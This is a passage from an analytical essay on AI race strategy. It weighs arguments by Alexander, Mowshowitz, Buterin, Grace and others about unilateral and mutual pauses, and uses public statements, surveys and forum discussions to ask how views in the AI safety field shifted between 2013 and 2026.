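In the earlier example, suppose one senior researcher's resignation lowers the chance that the careful company leads from 100% to 99%. That lowers the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points. The resignation makes up for this loss if it also raises the chance of a mutual pause from zero to about 0.7%. One person is unlikely to have that much influence, but most employees' departures would also lower the company's chance of leading by far less than a percentage point. A well-known researcher who can get on television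 has a better case for quitting than an unknown engineer whose work makes models safer.

Mowshowitz thinks quitting in protest obviously works. Jacob Coxon's widely read post in September is good evidence that a resignation can get attention, but much weaker evidence that one can bring about a pause, since neither of Coxon's former employers stopped. Coxon's resignation was also unusual, and the fiftieth like it would probably get less coverage.

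Mowshowitz also disagrees with Alexander about who has to justify themselves. Alexander asks supporters of a unilateral stop what they would do if the race went on, whereas Mowshowitz asks people who are building something that might kill everyone to justify continuing. He does not strictly believe in moral rules that hold whatever the consequences, but he thinks building such a thing looks like a clear violation of one.

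Putting the burden of proof on the builders is reasonable, because they are imposing the risk on people who never agreed to it. But Alexander argues in their defense that the risk would be greater if they stopped. That defense needs evidence that each careful company has reduced the risk by more than it has added by speeding up the race, and nobody has produced a convincing estimate. A company in this position could at least publish its own estimate and say what would change its mind.

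The two men also differ over how to divide the work. Mowshowitz agrees that the world should pursue Plan A while preparing for Plan C, but he doesn't think each person or group has to do both. A campaigner in Washington can work only for a pause while a researcher in San Francisco prepares for its failure. Dividing the work this way removes some of the conflict between the plans, but the campaigner may still persuade the researcher to quit.

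### The comparison with nationalism

Buterin's objection, published on 28 November, is more about ethics than probabilities. He compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that openly calls for American dominance, and argues that despite their different tones, both amount to the good side racing to build dangerous AI first.

Buterin takes his standard from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. Alexander argued that people should prefer "asymmetric" weapons, which work better for those who are in the right. Honest debate is asymmetric because true things are easier to prove, while violence works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin thinks Plan C fails this test because building the most powerful AI first works equally well for a careful company and for a careless one that believes itself careful. If every company followed the plan, they would all race, each trying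 to save the world from the others.

Buterin blames both open nationalism and Plan C on a change among AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area, from a "large-coalition" outlook to a "small-coalition" one. People with the first outlook look for terms that nearly everyone could accept, including their opponents, while people with the second want a few trustworthy groups to get into a strong position and then do good with it.

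Buterin also argues that neither of the common views of AI's future supports the plan. If AI will be about as important as the industrial revolution, people everywhere should share it, and no small group in one country should control it. If AI could destroy the world within three years, nobody should be building it at full speed. He has some sympathy for the Chinese companies that release open-weight models, and he can't take it seriously when people call them "distillation attackers". He says he has medium confidence in all this.

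Under Plan C, the careful companies are supposed to use up their lead working on safety, which sets the plan apart from ordinary nationalism. But the rest of the world has no way to make them do this once they are ahead, and Amodei's entente strategy has the same problem.

Alexander answered that he is entirely in favour of bargains that benefit everyone, which is why a mutual pause is his first choice. What he rejects is the idea that if the bargaining fails, the better side should surrender. In the part of his answer that Pace quotes, he offers four analogies:

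- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- He hates war, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert.
- He would welcome mutual nuclear disarmament, but he doesn't want any country to disarm while its enemies keep their weapons.
- He wishes nobody used Twitter, but he stays on it because otherwise bad people would dominate it.

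Ukraine is the least convincing of these, because a Ukrainian victory wouldn't risk killing everyone on Earth. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison, since they could destroy both sides. But a country can keep them for decades without using them, and they are useful because its enemies fear retaliation. A company can't deter its rivals with an unfinished superintelligence, and the danger comes from finishing it.

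Pace offers other analogies, in which the second group creates the same danger as the first. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government stops the cartels, Pace asks, should it reward the citizens or arrest them too? In another, a company tries to beat a social media platform that kills its users by building one that also kills its users, and promises to fix the problem once everyone has joined.

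These examples better show why a good motive doesn't make a dangerous project safe. But the Mexican example assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups, and Alexander would presumably want such a government to stop both AI companies too. Alexander's analogies are about what to do when no such authority exists. Congress could stop all the American companies, so Pace's analogy fits the race among them fairly well, but it fits the race between the United States and China much less well.

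### Too little restraint or too much

On 10 November, Katja Grace published a list of her disagreements with colleagues, which is relevant to the whole dispute, though it is not mainly a reply to Alexander. Grace thinks sophisticated people worry too much about getting AI rules exactly right. She argues that bad rules will often just slow AI down by accident, and that an unnecessary delay does very little harm compared with letting dangerous AI go ahead.

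Grace also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters say. Grace compares the worry to that of a person on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) argues the opposite in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*. According to wolajacy, AI is advancing quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and a pause would frighten them away, leaving progress to depend on the slow improvement of chips. Wolajacy also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that there may never be a better chance to build it than now.

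A pause could well cause a financial crash, since investors have paid for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving quickly. It is less clear that they would stay away for good. Companies could keep selling their existing models, and the promise that attracted investors would remain when the pause ended. Grace's view seems more likely for a pause of a few years, but it is harder to defend for a hardwired pause, which would deliberately remove the chips and factories companies would need to restart.

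Grace's argument is a much stronger case for laws and treaties that slow everyone than for one company stopping alone. Alexander's objection to SURA is that it will restrain only the careful companies, in which case dangerous AI might arrive at almost the same time from someone worse. He also has a separate worry about too much restraint, and warned on Astral Codex Ten that the deal with China might fall apart if a joint slowdown went on too long. A unilateral stop can be a mistake even if too little restraint can do far more harm than too much.

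Grace and Alexander also disagree less about publicity than the label SURA suggests. Grace denies that involving the public is very dangerous, and Alexander agrees that public awareness helps Plan A.

### The statement against Anthropic

Plan C needs a company that is more careful than its rivals, and Anthropic is the usual candidate. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety organised a public statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pause commitments that Anthropic dropped in February.

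The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Some signers were safety researchers and others were accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster. A group this mixed can agree that Anthropic isn't safe without agreeing on what it should do, so the signatures are weak evidence of support for a unilateral stop.

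Anthropic defends its strategy with the argument it gave when it dropped the commitments: if a careful company pauses while others go on, the least careful ones set the pace. This defence depends on Anthropic being safer than whoever would replace it, though not necessarily safe, and on its using its lead accordingly. Someone could sign the statement and still think that Anthropic should stay in the race because OpenAI would be worse. But if Anthropic is no more careful than its rivals, the careful and careless cases in the calculation are the same. Handing over the lead would then do no harm, and even a small chance of starting a mutual pause would be a good enough reason to stop.

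## How many people changed their minds

In 2022, Katja Grace argued for slowing AI down, and she still does. Dario Amodei warned about a race with China in 2017, proposed in 2024 that democracies gain the upper hand, and called for a slower pace in 2026. The best-known arguments about racing have changed roughly as Amodei's recommendations have, but we can't tell from this how many other people changed their minds as he did.

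A field can seem to shift because its members change their views, people with different views join, or people who hold one view gain power and attention. Suppose 90 of a field's 100 members oppose seeking a national lead. If 300 newcomers arrive, half opposing a lead and half favouring one, opposition falls from 90% to 60% without anyone changing their mind. If a few supporters of a lead then come to run large companies, journalists may quote them far more often than they quote the majority.

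Researchers could separate these effects by questioning the same people every few years. The surveys described below each covered a different group once, so the best evidence that someone changed their mind is what they said in public at different times.

### Ten figures and groups

The table uses the four stances described at the start: cooperating so that losing matters less, seeking a lead, slowing down or halting together, and stopping regardless of what others do. An empty cell doesn't mean the person had no view at the time. The last column is empty where there aren't two statements to compare.

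| Who | Earlier position | Latest position | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Shulman | 2013–14: cooperation | | |
| Amodei | 2017: warned about a US–China race | November 2026: joint slowdown while keeping a democratic lead | Moved twice: to a democratic lead by 2024, then towards a slowdown |
| Altman | 2017: national lead; 2018: cooperation | September 2026: joint slowdown | Unclear |
| Tegmark | January 2017: cooperation | October 2025: joint halt to superintelligence | Changed |
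| Alexander | August 2022: lead | October 2026: joint pause, with a lead as the fallback | Changed |
| Karnofsky | December 2022: lead for careful developers | February 2026: much the same | Did not change |
| Grace | December 2022: slowdown | November 2026: stopping dangerous AI soon | Did not change |
| Yudkowsky and his institute | | 2025: joint halt by treaty | |
| Hendrycks | | March 2025: competition in chips, but no bid for a monopoly on superintelligence | |
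| Kokotajlo | | July 2026: joint slowdown | |

Of the three who clearly changed, only Amodei moved towards supporting a national lead, and he has since partly moved back. Tegmark's institute asked developers in 2017 to cooperate on safety standards, and by 2025 it wanted a ban on superintelligence. Alexander also ended up further from racing than he began. In an August 2022 Astral Codex Ten post on why the AI safety movement wasn't fighting the AI companies, he wrote that the biggest problem was China, which American regulations wouldn't affect. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. He thought an agreement with China sounded very hard, but conceded that solving alignment might be harder. By October 2023 he thought that short, carefully designed pauses could help a lot, and a global pause is now his first choice.

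Altman is difficult to classify because his 2017 pitch to intelligence officials and OpenAI's 2018 charter suggest opposite stances. His statements may have varied with his audience as much as with time. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). His description of AI development as "walking a narrow middle path" commits OpenAI to very little (quoted in ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing as Trump insists he's not downplaying*).

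Amodei himself puts more emphasis on what has stayed the same. In his November essay, he writes that he joined the field in 2014, was working on the risks by 2016, and came to believe that a company which built AI carefully could pull the others towards better practices. He says this theory "remains the same today" but the speed of events has changed. He still thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. So he changed his recommendation twice, but his reasons apparently changed much less. Because the same reasons have supported both hurrying and slowing down, an outsider who knew only those reasons could not have predicted which of the three recommendations he would make.

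Yudkowsky's largest change came before 2014. He and others founded his institute in 2000 to bring about superintelligence sooner, partly because he feared that nanotechnology would otherwise destroy humanity. He later decided that superintelligence was itself the main danger, and came to favor caution. That reversal is bigger than any in the table.

These ten rows cover prominent people who have written about racing, so they provide little evidence about everyone else. They also leave out the best-known newcomer, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was a child in 2014 and had no earlier opposition to racing to abandon. When he argued in 2024 that the free world must prevail, the public case for a democratic lead became much stronger without anyone changing their mind.

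### What surveys can show

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) is the survey closest to the question. It covered about 125 alignment researchers in spring 2024, a few months before Aschenbrenner's essay. Roughly two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development, so this part of the field had not turned hawkish by then.

The question was too broad to place anyone among the four stances. Berg acknowledged that it didn't separate a full pause from a dramatic slowdown, and said it was meant to find out whether researchers thought the current pace was acceptable. Someone could have agreed whether they wanted a treaty against superintelligence, a few months' delay by all American companies, or a slowdown only if China joined.

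The sample wasn't random either. Berg and colleagues recruited nearly everyone by posting on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about misalignment, and gave $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response. One respondent later wrote that they took part because a training programme that needed the money had advertised the survey, and that they weren't sure they counted as an alignment researcher. Still, the respondents included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they helped lead an alignment organisation.

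Only about 40% of the survey's respondents had been in the field for two years or more, so most had joined since about spring 2022. With that much turnover, average opinion could change a great deal even if no older member changed their mind. But the newcomers may have made the field less hawkish. A reader who filtered the public data found that about 75% of respondents who had never published a paper supported pausing, compared with about 55% of those who had. Having published is only a rough sign of experience, though, and people who joined the field by taking jobs in government or at AI companies were probably less likely to see the survey, which was posted on LessWrong.

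Effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Surveys of its members give different results depending on who answers. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* also covers about 250 effective altruists, who rated AI risk as a less promising cause than global health or animal welfare. In the discussion that followed, a critic cited a larger survey in which more than 500 employees of effective altruist organisations ranked AI risk and biosecurity highest. The two surveys worded the question differently, which may explain part of the gap. But since results from active members can differ on whether AI is a priority at all, a small survey is a poor guide to what members think about China.

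The organisers of an invitation-only summit in February 2026 asked a more senior group where people working on existential risk should put more effort. Of the 59 attendees who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average they leaned very slightly towards less work on misaligned AI taking over. The question was about extra resources, so someone could think misalignment was the greater danger but already got enough attention.

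This result fits a field that has grown more worried about who controls AI, which is one of the main concerns behind the democratic lead. But an American president or company could also use AI to seize power, so it isn't clear that the attendees wanted the United States to stay ahead. One critic thought the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking on existential risk, and pointed out that the organisers had recommended memos arguing for more work on this danger.

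Surveys of AI researchers in general reach far more people, but most of them are not AI safety thinkers. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 researchers in 2019 who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Well before the chip controls, these researchers had little trust in Chinese technology companies. They also had little trust in national militaries, so their distrust of China had not made them trust the institutions that would fight for a national lead.

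In Grace's 2023 survey, AI researchers disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Tech Brew (2025) reports that in a later survey, researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development. This fits the idea that people race because they think nobody can stop, but liking fast progress could also give people a reason to believe it can't be stopped.

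### What people in the field remember

Forum comments are weaker evidence than a good survey, but they cover years in which nobody seems to have surveyed people on this question. In November 2024, a congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI. Members of the Effective Altruism Forum then argued, in a discussion that Ben West started, about whether their movement was partly to blame.

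One commenter recalled that effective altruists had relied much more on "we need to beat China" arguments two to four years earlier, and thought that this was "the mainstream position just before ChatGPT was released". If so, this group would have been most hawkish in about 2021 and 2022 and become more interested in a pause afterwards, rather than moving from early caution to later hawkishness. Alexander similarly recalls that hopes for a pause rose only after ChatGPT. But the commenter's main example was Alexander's 2022 essay, so the two recollections are not independent.

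Another participant remembered the period differently, and suggested this was because they had spent more time with people influenced by Yudkowsky, who compared a race to monkeys fighting over who gets to eat a poisoned banana first. The first commenter found this explanation plausible. Both may be accurately describing different circles of friends.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought that people mostly adopted the hawkish view after spending time in Washington. Anyone there who said that AI would be extremely powerful but that there was no hurry to beat China to it would find few allies. If so, these people did change their minds, though perhaps more because of their colleagues than because of arguments. People who were already hawkish may also have been more likely to take jobs in Washington and to keep them.

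Habryka also said he had heard from many people that needing to beat China was one of Anthropic's main early reasons for building advanced models. This is hearsay, but he was about 80% confident that it was true. If it is, Amodei's first move came several years before he published the entente strategy, since Anthropic was founded in 2021.

Support for chip controls is an unreliable sign of hawkishness, because people can support them for different reasons. One commenter remembered CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy funded, for research showing that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, which its staff hoped would calm fears of a race. The commenter also said that some people liked export controls because they held China back without speeding up American AI. Habryka replied that everything he had read in favour of the controls was about beating China. Both could be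 right, but a count of supporters would not separate the two motives.

Experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) were also divided. Some thought the AI safety movement had made a mistake by contributing to the race, others by calling for a pause.

Turnover could also explain the change that Vitalik Buterin sees in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene, even if few people there changed their minds. His main example is Alexander, but Alexander's record on the narrower question of racing suggests the opposite.

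### Tegmark's two camps

In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark wrote that the community had increasingly split into two camps. People in Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They think someone will inevitably build it, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B don't want anybody to race, because they expect the result to be uncontrollable or tyrannical.

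Tegmark's evidence was who had signed two public statements. Amodei, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all signed a 2023 statement about the risk of extinction from AI. Tegmark invited the heads of all the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, but none did.

This doesn't show that they changed their minds between 2023 and 2025, because signing the first statement didn't commit anyone to a view about racing. A person could consistently believe in both years that AI might kill everyone and that their own company should build it first. The 2025 statement may have revealed a disagreement that the earlier one had hidden. Tegmark partly makes this point when he says the new statement "conveniently separates the two groups".

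Refusing to sign is also weak evidence of wanting to race. One commenter who had signed in 2023 declined in 2025 because the new statement made a ban depend partly on public support, and they distrusted deciding such questions by popular vote. Another objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition, and feared that a ban would drive development into secrecy. A third was annoyed that neither of Tegmark's camps fit their view, which was to try hard for global coordination, prepare for its failure, and not ask a relatively responsible company to stop alone. Alexander took a similar position a year later. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply to Tegmark, rejects the two-camp framing as counterproductive.

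One anonymous commenter had once wanted to build superintelligence "before someone evil" did, but gave that up after realising how hard alignment was. They now expected Camp B to fail and worked on making Camp A's systems less dangerous, while helping Camp B where it had a chance. This is another case of someone moving away from racing, though a single comment can't show how common that is.

### Who gained power

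Several people in these discussions thought that a minority with hawkish views had become influential. On West's thread, Michael Dickens saw a fairly strong consensus among ordinary effective altruists that arms races are bad, but suspected that policy staff and company leaders disagreed. Dickens reasoned that people who start companies to build AGI must already believe that building it is right. A reader who shared *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* on the Effective Altruism Forum went further, concluding "with dismay" that most of the movement, or at least most of its money, power and influence, was in Camp A.

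Dickens and this reader disagree about what most members believe, but they agree about the people in charge. Counting forum comments can't settle which of them is right about the members, and the answer also depends on who counts as a member. On West's thread, some people called Aschenbrenner an effective altruist because he had helped run one of the movement's funds, while others said he had since left to found an investment firm. Counting him and the companies' policy staff makes the field look more hawkish than counting only researchers.

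The growth of the AI companies is easier to establish. In 2013 the best-known writers on racing were academics with little power over AI development. By September 2026, as Karpf notes, Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was talking about a potential market of $30 trillion. When Amodei published an essay, the heads of rival companies replied within a day. A year earlier, the organizers of the survey that Tech Brew describes had complained that the range of views among AI researchers was being "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people".

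The same effect may have made the turn towards a slowdown in 2026 look larger than it was. About two-thirds of the alignment researchers who answered a survey in 2024 already wanted AI to slow down or pause, and Grace had argued for it since 2022. When Amodei and Altman accepted a slower pace in September 2026, they adopted a position that many people in the field had held for years. But in November Grace still reported many disagreements with "people around me".
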